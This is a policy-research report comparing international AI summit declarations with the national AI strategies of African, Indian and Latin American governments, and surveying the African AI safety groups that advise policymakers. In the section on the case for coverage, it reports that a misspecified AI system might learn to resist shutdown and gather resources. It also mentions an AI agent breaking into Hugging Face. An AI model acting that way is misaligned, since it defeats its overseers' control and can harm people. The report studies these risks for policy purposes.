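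### The Africa Declaration, BRICS and the G20

African governments had a chance to write their own summit text in Kigali in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit. According to the Centre for International Law in Singapore (CIL, 2025), 52 countries signed the Africa Declaration, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital development. The signatories included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa.

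The preamble to the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published by AI Expo Africa, acknowledges the "foundational outcomes" of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The commitments that follow mention none of the severe risks from the first two summits. The signatories mostly promised skills, data, computing power and a $60 billion investment fund. They also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel to support research on AI's risks, opportunities and social and economic effects in Africa. Its members could study loss of control, though the emphasis on "contextually relevant" research may steer them towards other subjects.

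The BRICS group is more interested in future systems. Brazil, India and South Africa are members, and the group's leaders welcomed Nigeria as a partner country in their July 2025 declaration (BRICS, 2025). In a separate statement on AI, the leaders called for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. They warned that a few actors could control AGI, which would worsen inequality and make other countries more dependent. They did not consider the risk that these actors could fail to control the technology itself.

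Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders called for humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight" and for governments to address "both immediate and long-term risks". Their examples of misuse were fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. The guidelines exclude military AI. The phrase "long-term risks" could be stretched to include loss of control, but the leaders gave no sign that they meant this.

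The G20 (2024) declaration, from the digital ministers' meeting in Maceió in September 2024 under Brazil's presidency, has even less on frontier risk. It presents AI mainly as a way to promote growth and sustainable development, and the main dangers it links to AI are wider digital divides and more disinformation. The most serious harm it mentions is that false information could contribute to instability and violent extremism. It does not address frontier models. South Africa, which held the next presidency, outlined its plans there for work on AI, digital public services, small businesses and internet access. The plans did not include frontier risk, but they show only what South Africa intended before its presidency began.

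### Expert panels and the network of institutes

Some of these governments also take part in bodies that study AI risk, which is a larger commitment than endorsing a declaration. The United Nations bodies have the widest membership. One General Assembly resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab. The panel is meant to supply evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects on society, while the Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss policy.

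Before the resolution, the Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to starting both, and BRICS leaders promised to help put them into operation with a meaningful role for developing countries. Neither appears in the New Delhi declaration, which is odd because India had endorsed the Paris and BRICS texts. DFRLab interprets the omission as a sign that parallel efforts are diverging.

Support for the UN bodies is poor evidence of concern about runaway AI, however. BRICS leaders wanted the UN at the centre because they thought other forums lacked legitimacy and left out developing countries, and a government can believe that even if it considers loss of control absurd. Kenya's more recent involvement in UN work also concerns skills. In July 2026 the Kenyan university JKUAT became a founding member of a UN-supported network for AI training and capacity, according to its own announcement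 (JKUAT, 2026).

The International AI Safety Report deals with severe risk more directly. Mexico and all six of the Bletchley countries compared here nominated members to the expert panel for its 2026 edition. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) reports that representatives of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had already advised on the 2025 edition. That edition covered biological attacks and loss of control and came out in January 2025, two months before Kenya launched its strategy. Kenya's advisory role was evidently not enough to bring those subjects into the strategy.

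Kimaiyo (2026) reported in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that policymakers and researchers at Daystar University heard the main findings of the 2026 edition in September 2026. The government was working on its separate policy for AI and emerging technologies at the time, so the findings could still affect the unfinished text.

Kenya is also the only country from the three regions in the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without an institute of its own, while India has one but isn't a member.

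At the network's launch, members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of participant, repeated over time and reproducible, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The network's early work covered synthetic content and the testing of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated testing, described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Kenyan officials could use the list to question foreign suppliers about their tests without first building a laboratory of their own.

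Wiaterek and colleagues argue that countries missing from such forums also lose access to risk information that nobody would otherwise volunteer. They describe Africa as excluded from the network, which is true of every African country except Kenya.

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its work on testing has continued, and members met again in Seoul in 2026, as Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), reported. The name change is less informative here than the change in wording at the summits.

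### Signatures beside domestic texts

The last column below gives the result for loss of control in each issuer's main domestic or continental text.

| Issuer | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Loss of control in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Half named in the bill; regulators assigned |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly named, through a principle of human control |
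| Colombia | No | No | No | Yes | Open |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named, with safeguards but no responsible body |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named in the passages compared |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly named in the 2024 draft; not explained |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No | Not named in the passages compared |
| African Union | No | No | Commission only | No | "Existential risks" mentioned once |

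South Africa and the AU endorsed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts, so their strategies don't contradict what they signed. Those strategies omit loss of control or mention it only vaguely, as does the Paris statement they signed. Kenya has the clearest gap between what it signed and its strategy. It endorsed all four texts, advised on the scientific report and joined the network, but the eight concerns in its strategy don't include an AI system acting against its operators.

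India, by contrast, discussed loss of control under a separate heading in its November 2025 guidelines, but the declaration from the summit it hosted three months later leaves the subject out.

### Explanations for the gap

Different people may write the summit texts and the domestic ones. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, represented Kenya at the network's launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The information ministry published the national strategy four months later. The separation is wider in Brazil, where the government agreed to the Bletchley Declaration while the Senate rewrote the AI bill.

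India is a useful comparison because one ministry worked on both the summit and the national guidelines. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry co-chaired the Paris summit's working group on AI governance, which brought together 29 states and met for seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, lists safety frameworks among the group's subjects. The ministry released the guidelines nine months after the summit, and they name loss of control as a risk. Three countries are too few to prove the explanation, and separate offices in Nairobi may well have talked to each other. Still, it fits Kenya, Brazil and India, and officials could confirm or refute it by saying who cleared each text.

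The host country's influence explains the changes between summits better than it explains the gap between summit texts and the governments' own strategies. Britain chose "safety" as its theme and India chose "impact", as the Atlantic Council (2025) noted before the New Delhi meeting. The Week reported that India had shifted attention from frontier risks to development. Officials had prepared much of the wording before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a copy of the Paris statement that circulated three days before that summit. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), an advance copy of the New Delhi text, still has a blank for the number of countries.

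The advance copy from New Delhi was a "revised" one, though, so India probably didn't write the declaration alone. Judging by India's own guidelines, its officials had probably considered loss of control, but they may have left it out to attract more signatories. Oman Observer reported that India delayed the declaration's release by a day for that purpose. The United States endorsed the text even though, according to the same newspaper, the head of its delegation said it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), by the Indian analyst Lokendra Sharma, argues that getting a large group to agree generally requires diluted language.

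None of the four summit texts creates a legal duty, a deadline with a penalty or a budget. CEPA describes the breadth of support in New Delhi as deliberate, since the text sets no hard expectations for testing, disclosure or liability. Amba Kak, who leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the result as "generic voluntary promises", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. If a minister can endorse a warning about bioweapons in Seoul without the government having to hire any specialists at home, the warning may never reach the people writing the national strategy.

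Signatures are weak evidence of intent because signing requires little of a government, but that doesn't explain which governments signed which documents. Nigeria and South Africa stayed off the New Delhi list, although joining would have required almost nothing of them. Kenya joined the testing network, which requires at least some staff time. The absence of these governments from the smaller testing group of 2023 and 2024 is also ambiguous, since they may have declined or never been invited.

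Timing can explain the difference between national policy and summit commitments only for Rwanda, whose policy predates the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Nigeria's draft, Kenya's strategy and the Senate's final version of Brazil's bill all came after that summit. Chile introduced its bill six months after Bletchley, in the same month as the Seoul meeting, which was too early to draw on the Seoul text.

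The order of the summits may have mattered more than the dates of the strategies. When Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025, the latest summit text was from Paris and had no wording on severe risk. Kenya's drafters would have had to go back to the Seoul text to find any. Nigeria's 2025 strategy does cite an earlier summit text, the Bletchley declaration.

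## Arguments over whether these strategies should cover catastrophic risk

Supporters and opponents of covering catastrophic risk in these strategies both accept that governments in Africa, India and Latin America host few frontier developers, employ few AI specialists and have many other urgent problems. They disagree about what such governments should do. Much of the argument is about how large the danger is, but the number of officials who should work on it depends just as much on whether they could reduce it.

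### The case from vulnerability

The fullest case for coverage comes from Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi. The argument has three steps:

1. Within five to ten years, developers may build AI that does economically valuable work at least as well as people, and businesses and governments almost everywhere will adopt it.
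2. Such AI would do the most damage in countries with existing weaknesses, including weak institutions, economies that depend on cheap labour, recurring wars and high public trust in technology.
3. Governments there could not keep it out once it was on the internet, so they should try to influence it while developers are still building it.

Later events have supported the first step of the argument. In 2024 the five researchers' example of an autonomous AI agent was one that had ordered a pizza from a local restaurant, and nineteen months later OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face.

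For the second step, they describe six harms. Companies could automate work they now send to poorer countries. Wars could become far more destructive, because foreign powers that already supply drones to armed groups could supply AI weapons too. A capable model might guide a group through making a biological weapon. Repressive governments could use AI agents to watch dissidents around the clock in countries where the courts are too weak to stop them. AI could manipulate people who trust technology and have had little schooling. Western values built into the models could displace other cultures.

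The sixth harm is mass death from an AI system that pursues goals nobody wanted. Developers can't yet specify exactly what they want a system to do, and the people who grade its answers during training sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake. A system trained this way might learn to avoid being shut down and to gather resources, because both would help with almost any goal.

The argument is weakest on this last harm. For the other five, Abungu and colleagues connect something AI could do to a particular weakness in the countries concerned, but they don't show that a runaway system would hurt Kenya more than Canada. They argue instead that deaths from such a system would be especially unjust in countries that had gained little from AI, and that extinction would violate the duty to future generations found in many of these countries' traditions. Those are good reasons to object to reckless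 development, but they leave unclear what a Kenyan ministry could do about it.

On the third step, the researchers point out that people can get around a national block with a virtual private network, as they do in China, and that the data centres running a model may be abroad. In late 2024 they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how AI was used in its country. Opponents of covering catastrophic risk could accept all of this and conclude that these governments should work on something else. The researchers' own conclusion follows only if a government that can't control AI at home has some influence over the companies building it abroad.

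### Who would suffer most

After the break-in at Hugging Face, it is hard to dispute that harm from frontier models crosses borders. A pathogen would not need an internet connection to do so. A sceptic can reply that such dangers call for international rules, not a paragraph in Rwanda's AI policy. But those rules might fail, and only Rwanda's officials can decide what its hospitals would do then.

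The claim that poorer countries would suffer more needs more care. Sandra Tombe's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) makes this claim about Africa, which it describes as more exposed to harm and as having less infrastructure and influence. Segun and colleagues give the example of Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where false information led people to refuse treatment and even attack health workers. Health workers would face the same distrust in an outbreak of an engineered disease, and AI could produce the rumours faster.

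Weak infrastructure can also protect people. The African Union reported that about 590 million Africans lacked electricity, according to *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), an analysis of 99 of the organisation's documents. If an AI agent shut down the grid, a village without a connection would lose little directly, though its nearest hospital might lose a great deal. The argument that weak infrastructure makes countries more vulnerable is therefore stronger for pathogens than for cyberattacks. This protection is shrinking as governments move payments and public services online. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, according to Segun and colleagues, although that figure doesn't measure successful attacks.

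### Whether these governments have influence

Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI will affect every state, so every state should have had a chance to shape the rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in those rules. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, makes a practical case for including such countries, because companies could otherwise exploit the gaps between national rules.

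The best reply is that a few countries make most of the technology, so they could reduce most of the risk, and they would agree faster without involving other countries. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* acknowledges this argument but makes the opposite case. LaForge's *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (2024) gives evidence for the argument's premise, reporting that developers in the United States, Western Europe or China made 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models.

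Abungu had tried to answer this objection a year before the paper on vulnerability. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) looked for ways governments outside the main AI powers could affect the development of dangerous models. Some of their suggestions are much stronger than others.

Data centres are probably the best source of leverage. Amazon and Microsoft have each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity in India, and a government can attach conditions to the land and power such projects need. Few African governments have that option, because the continent has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to *From Divide to Delivery*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

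Data work gives less influence. Many developers rely on workers in poorer countries to label data and grade a model's answers. The three researchers suggested raising wages or taxes in that industry to make advanced models more expensive to build, but admitted that the leading companies might just pay the higher price. Developers can also replace some human grading with grading by another AI model, and a tax high enough to deter them from hiring would put the workers out of work.

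Their main historical example is climate policy. At the 2015 Paris talks, India insisted that rich countries should make the deepest cuts in emissions. The final agreement says developed countries should lead with absolute reductions, and only encourages developing ones to move in that direction. But India was the world's third-largest emitter, so an agreement without it would have achieved much less. American companies don't need India's cooperation in the same way to train a model, although they want its customers.

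Minerals also came up at the UN, where the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to cobalt, and Lamola linked Africa's role in rule-making to its minerals. Threatening to withhold minerals would be risky, because an exporter that followed through would lose income at once while the buyer looked for another supplier. Both leaders seem to want a larger share of the AI economy more than they want limits on what developers build.

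Competition among suppliers may help more. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes how China, India and the Gulf states are giving poorer countries more choice in AI technology. A ministry with four bidders can ask each for its safety test results, but it can also choose the cheapest without asking for any.

Governments could therefore have some influence and still not use it against catastrophic risk. The best recent evidence that some want to use it this way comes from the AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI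 risks within a year.

### Present needs and the limits of authority

Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, took a very different line at the UN in September. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said in a speech that his vice president, Kashim Shettima, read out for him. Tinubu acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but emphasised what AI could do for health care, education and farming.

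A serious argument for putting development ahead of catastrophic risk is that people die now because a clinic has no doctor or a farmer gets no warning of a drought, and AI could help with both. Okolo (2023), in *AI in the Global South*, identifies internet access and electricity as challenges for these countries and wants governments to invest in local researchers and digital skills. At the New Delhi summit, the former Indian official Amitabh Kant warned that countries which supply much of AI's training data could find themselves priced out of its benefits, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models*. Progress since 2025 strengthens the case for covering catastrophic risk, but it also strengthens this argument, because a clinic that can't afford a model misses out on more as models improve.

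However, urgent needs don't determine how much attention a rarer danger deserves. Health ministries treat malaria every day and also prepare for epidemics that may never come. Present needs are a good reason to keep catastrophic risk from dominating an AI strategy, but they don't give much reason to leave it out.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further than Tinubu and promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. That position would prevent many rules against biased loan software as well as rules on frontier models, so people who care most about present harms can't easily adopt it.

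The argument that these governments lack authority over frontier developers is harder to answer. A Brazilian regulator can inspect a hospital in São Paulo but not a training run in California, so time spent on the hospital will probably achieve more. In Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI*, Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, makes the related point that African countries need to be clear about what they want to do with AI. Grigorian's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* makes a similar argument about money, recommending better governance and adoption over costly industrial policies. Even Abungu and colleagues concede that AI expertise and money are scarce in these countries while "other priorities are endless".

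Lack of capacity hasn't stopped these governments from writing about other difficult subjects, though. Turobov found that the African Union treats missing infrastructure as a reason to act, and that it has called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons that its members would struggle to enforce. Turobov also warns that ambition without institutions can lead to confusion, which is a good reason to assign any new duty to a specific office.

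The last objection is that talk of catastrophe gives rich countries an excuse to keep chips and models for themselves. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said in September that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. The fear is more reasonable than it was in 2023, because American and European politicians are now openly debating how to slow frontier development.

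The clearest existing restrictions are American export controls, which, according to CSIS's *An Open Door*, threaten developing countries' ability to build AI systems as a side effect of an effort to hold back China. So Nigeria wouldn't get more chips by leaving the risk of losing control of AI out of its strategy. A government that has thought about that risk can also better distinguish a limit that would reduce it from one that mainly protects an American company's market.

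### A ministry with ten staff

The size of a risk and the power to reduce it need separate estimates, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ministry in a country of 50 million people has ten AI specialists, enough for two teams of five, and three possible tasks for the coming year.

| Task for a team of five | Deaths at risk in the country this year | Share of the risk the team removes | Expected lives saved |
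|---|---|---|---|
| Test clinic software in local languages | 300, almost certain | 20% | 60 |
| Rehearse shutdowns and manual fallbacks in hospitals and power stations | 1% chance of 20,000, or 200 expected | 20% | 40 |
| Lobby abroad for limits on frontier models | 0.1% chance of 5 million, or 5,000 expected | 0.02% | 1 |

Lobbying addresses by far the largest risk, but the ministry can do little to reduce that risk, so the two teams should take the other tasks. This conclusion would hold even if the officials thought a catastrophe ten times as likely, since lobbying would then save only ten expected lives. To match the rehearsals, lobbying would have to remove 0.8% of the risk, 40 times the share in the table. The officials could therefore disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe and still agree on what to do.

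A coalition could change the answer. Suppose that twenty governments, each contributing five people, could together remove 2% of the risk, saving 100 expected lives in this country alone. If the coalition would collapse without this ministry, its team adds all 100. If the other nineteen governments would still achieve 95% of the effect, the team adds only five. The case for lobbying is therefore stronger for a country whose participation others are waiting for, as India's sometimes is, than for a small country that joins late.

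The comparison also depends on whose lives the ministry counts. If the same catastrophe killed a tenth of people everywhere, about 800 million, lobbying would save an expected 160 lives worldwide, more than either of the other tasks. Ministries mostly answer to their own citizens, but anyone who appeals to humanity or future generations implicitly uses the worldwide figure.

The 0.02% is the least reliable number in the table because nobody can measure how much a delegation reduces the chance of a disaster. The example also assumes that teams can't be split. One official who read developers' test results and passed warnings to the health ministry might do more good than a fifth person testing clinic software.

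The rehearsals are the most useful part of the example for strategy writers, because they prepare for a rare and very large harm but take place in buildings the government can inspect. The argument from authority therefore supports covering catastrophic risk through rehearsals, though it counts against assigning half the staff to diplomacy.

### Measures that serve both aims

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to use for both everyday harms and catastrophic risk, because one form could record a triage tool's mistakes and an AI agent's near misses. At Bridgetown, Guterres called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. Small countries would gain most from this, because they may have no serious incidents of their own to learn from before it is too late.

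Cyber defence also helps with both. Keeping criminals out of a payment system makes it harder for an AI agent to break in, whoever is directing the agent. The payment company would still need a way to cut off its own agents.

Tests in local languages, which can cover dangerous requests as well as health advice, also had some support at the Bridgetown summit. Guterres wanted countries to get better at checking whether AI works safely in local conditions (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). At the same summit, Mottley called safety and inclusion inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people. Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs, which could run safety tests as well as local projects.

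These measures mostly help a country notice and respond to a problem. None would stop a developer abroad from training a dangerous model.

### Where the aims conflict

The hardest conflict is over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. They appeal to countries with little money. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI said in November 2026 that countries could adapt such models to local needs at modest cost and so "sidestep many AI risks". Ten days later, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models had done worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as agents.

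Both can be right, because the risk depends on what a model is allowed to do. A health ministry that uses an open model only to translate leaflets into Hausa faces little risk from the model's behaviour as an agent. The same model needs much stronger safeguards if it has access to patient records and permission to order drugs.

Cheap open models also weaken the claim that these governments have nothing to regulate, since a company in Lagos or Bengaluru can now modify one and become a developer itself. In 2023, Abungu and colleagues proposed that anyone fine-tuning the most advanced open models should assess the risks and report them to a government agency. If the assessment found severe risk, a developer whose model matched the leading ones would need approval to release it. Abungu and colleagues accepted that this would require a capable agency, and thought India could run one.

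Such a rule wouldn't stop someone who secretly downloaded the same model to plan an attack. Limits on the original release could, but they would also keep the model from the health ministry and every local startup. A government has to choose between preventing such misuse and keeping access to the model, and its choice should depend on what the model can do. It could decide in advance which test result would lead it to support limits, such as a finding that the model reliably guides a novice through making a pathogen.

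## AI safety groups and their work with policymakers

AI risk specialists have most clearly influenced these governments' strategies and bills when officials asked them to help draft the text. Outside groups have published papers, answered consultations and trained students, but that work is much harder to trace to a specific line in a strategy or bill. Most of the African groups are also small and new, and depend heavily on foreign funding.

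An AI safety group's claim that it advises policymakers is weak evidence of influence, because the group may have changed a bill in a private meeting or only sent officials a newsletter they didn't read. An official text is better evidence if it credits the group or adopts an unusual proposal soon after the group made it.

### Specialists on the drafting teams

India has the best-documented case. Amlan Mohanty proposed loss of control as a risk category in a paper for the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras. He also sat on the committee whose guidelines later listed that category. CeRAI's head, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the committee.

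The IT ministry picked both experts itself, presumably knowing their views, so this was not lobbying. Ravindran still has access to the ministry through the expert committee it set up in April 2026. It is unclear what India's independent safety groups have achieved. Any comments they submitted on the January 2025 draft were competing for attention with thousands of others.

In its continental strategy, the African Union (AU) thanks Rachel Adams, who leads the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) calls her "a lead drafter" of the strategy. AI4D is a research programme that funds the center's work, so this is a partner's description, not an official one. If it is accurate, the strategy's narrow definition of safety is harder to explain, although one well-informed drafter may have little influence over a text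 that many officials have to approve.

In Latin America, the documented case of researchers influencing policymakers is the Montevideo Declaration. The ministers in Santiago borrowed from it, but nothing they took concerned frontier risk. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works in Spanish, and smaller groups in Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Colombia specialise in catastrophic risk, but it is unclear whether they have had a similar effect. Briefings to legislators often leave no public record, so a group could have more influence than its publications suggest, or none.

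### The Global Center on AI Governance

The Global Center on AI Governance is the largest of the African groups compared here, with a team of 13 and a network of about 150 researchers who collect data for its index of responsible AI. According to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), its funders include South Africa's science department and, from outside Africa, the Canadian, British and German governments' development bodies, the Gates Foundation and Luminate.

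Google and Meta have also commissioned work from the center. For Google, it designed a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, covering accountability, impact assessments and dispute resolution. Google paid for part of the training of officials who may have to investigate it. There is no evidence that either company influenced the content, but the center would be arguing for limits on two of its own clients if it wanted governments to restrict frontier developers.

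The center has good access to officials. It runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India, who discussed AI regulation and safety in private at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It also counts 16 appointments of its staff to "national and regional technical advisory bodies and academic positions". That total includes honorary lectureships as well as seats on official bodies, so it is a poor measure of influence on governments.

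At the same summit, the center helped launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, whose fifteen member organisations include CeRAI and two Latin American groups, ITS Rio and Derechos Digitales. Speakers at the launch included Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy. The network's stated work is to gather evidence of AI harms, run community-led assessments and share knowledge between regions. This description does not mention frontier models, though a member could use the network to compare how hospitals in Chennai and Nairobi shut down a faulty system.

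### The five-point plan

Segun and colleagues published their agenda for African AI safety in August 2025 and presented it at a webinar on 9 September. They cite the first Global Index on Responsible AI for their 26.8% figure.

| Proposal | What it involves | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| A human rights approach | Legal safeguards for the people most exposed to harm, who would also have a say in how others design and use AI | A university hub is recording harms to women and girls |
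| An African AI safety institute | Research, tests of African models and evaluations of frontier models | The same hub, but no sign of a continental institute |
| Public AI literacy | Online courses, school lessons and campaigns | A free course with over 1,000 registrants |
| An early warning system | Real-time detection of fakes and coordinated manipulation, with tests in more than 25 languages | Open |
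| A yearly AU forum on AI safety and security | A regular meeting at continental level | Open |

The last proposal is for an annual conference on AI safety and security, which the AU had already promised in its 2024 strategy. If one takes place, the strategy is more likely to be the cause than the proposal.

The Global Center on AI Governance planned its free course for 200 people and raised the limit when far more applied, though some who registered may not have finished. The course covers law, ethics, inequality and harms to women. This would help an official recognise an unfair system, but not necessarily one that resists its operators' control.

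Segun and colleagues describe the institute in the most detail. It would test models built in Africa, study risks on the continent and set up local teams for particular problems, such as manipulation of public opinion. It would also represent African priorities abroad. For frontier models, they say it should secure advanced computing power, which is scarce because Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

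Computing power would only partly solve that problem. With enough chips, the institute could download an open-weight model and run thousands of tests on it. The strongest closed models run on their developers' machines. The institute could send them questions as a customer, but it would need the developer's agreement to test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. An institute backed by the AU would be better placed than a university to ask for this.

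### Who else wants an institute

Segun and colleagues cite earlier proposals. Rumman Chowdhury called for an African institute in *Foreign Policy* in September 2024, and in May 2025 Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo proposed a regional safety taskforce under the African AI Council. The council now has its first 15 members, including Nigeria, so the taskforce would have a parent body.

Others have since made similar suggestions. Speakers at a roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* discussed creating several African institutes. South Africa's government included a national institute in the draft policy it withdrew in April 2026. Buza and Taha report that in the same month the AU's Peace and Security Council suggested an African Centre of Excellence on AI. These suggestions are weak evidence that the five-point plan persuaded anyone, because the AU's strategy had proposed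 a centre of excellence a year before the plan appeared.

The closest thing to an institute so far is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town (UCT). It opened on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, 19 days after the webinar. The paper and the hub were probably parts of one effort from the start, although the Global Center on AI Governance presents the hub as following from the paper. Few funders approve a multi-year grant in 19 days, and the hub's two leaders, Adams and Jonathan Shock, both co-wrote the paper.

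Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund the hub. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. Planned teaching includes a technical AI safety course in the mathematics department, workshops on red-teaming and a course in "AI diplomacy" for African policymakers. The hub also offers policymakers toolkits and technical help. According to UCT AI Initiative's *Google grant boosts UCT's AI-driven scientific breakthroughs*, the hub recruited in 2026 for a master's fellowship, running to 2028, on mapping AI harms and governance gaps.

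The hub has no official mandate, so it cannot require companies to show it their models or ministries to answer its questions. One of its main current projects concerns harms to women and girls, such as fake sexual images. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to build a classification and a register of cases. With a few more fields, the register could also record AI agents that exceed their instructions, though community groups are unlikely to be the first to notice such cases.

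### AI Safety Nigeria

AI Safety Nigeria has produced the most substantial policy document of the smaller groups, the study of Nigerian AI governance it published with Digital Policy Alert on 5 August 2026. The group's founder, Ayuba Tuodolo, and its head of programmes, Motiloluwa Oriowo, are among the study's eight writers.

The partnership made sense because the new organisation, with only a handful of staff, could use Digital Policy Alert's database to show where Nigeria stands and could not have built one like it. The database covers nine African countries back to 2020, using one method and checking each entry against primary sources. By July 2026 it included 2,017 AI policy measures worldwide.

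The study describes several measures that campaigners could build on. Nigeria agreed in Seoul to help develop thresholds for severe risks, including models that evade human oversight. Central bank standards will require Nigerian banks to run automated systems against money laundering from March 2028, with an independent check of their AI models every year. Campaigners could ask the central bank to add a shutdown test to that check. A Moroccan bill would require authorisation for AI in critical infrastructure, and a Nigerian legislator could propose a similar requirement.

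Buza and Taha recommend none of this. They conclude that Nigeria's approach is "strategy-led" and incremental, but leave readers to decide whether that is enough. The partners may have chosen a neutral survey because a ministry can circulate one more easily than a list of demands, but it gives officials no proposals to adopt or reject. The study is also too recent for its absence from Nigerian bills to show much about its influence.

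The official record of the group predates the study. In April 2026, the government's AI centre included the group in a compilation of developments since the national strategy (NCAIR, 2026). The entry describes a "newly formed" organisation that runs a fellowship, reading groups, workshops, boot camps and national meetings for young professionals, researchers and policymakers, and it cites the group's own website as its source.

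That shows that officials know about the group and are happy to be associated with it, but NCAIR lists no submission, briefing or draft to show that they changed anything on its advice. The preface also warns against assuming that the strategy caused the activities in the compilation, which range from university courses to a feature film. Still, the entry put the phrase "AI alignment" into a government publication.

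The group says it provides "research-informed guidance for policymakers", according to *AI Safety Nigeria*, its profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. The joint study is an example of the research, but there is no public example of a policymaker using it.

Its budget requests give an idea of its scale. Manifund's *Learn & Launch*, an appeal to fund a monthly training series, lists speakers' fees, refreshments and students' transport among its costs. Two of the staff it names also work for effective altruism groups. The effective altruism movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority.

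### Smaller and less certain cases

The ILINA Program in Nairobi has published some of the most direct work on catastrophic risk. In a September 2024 article, it asked whether the AU strategy contained concrete safety proposals or "high-tech hype". Ministers had adopted the strategy two months earlier, so the article came too late to change it, but Segun and colleagues later used it to argue that the strategy has little on technical safety. ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, also studies liability for harm from highly capable AI, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*.

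AI Safety South Africa mainly trains researchers. It ran a three-month fellowship for ten people in Cape Town that ended in April, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Each place costs about $20,500, according to the budget in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Stipends account for 46% of that, and computing power for 2%, or roughly $410, which is enough for small experiments but not for a serious evaluation of a frontier model.

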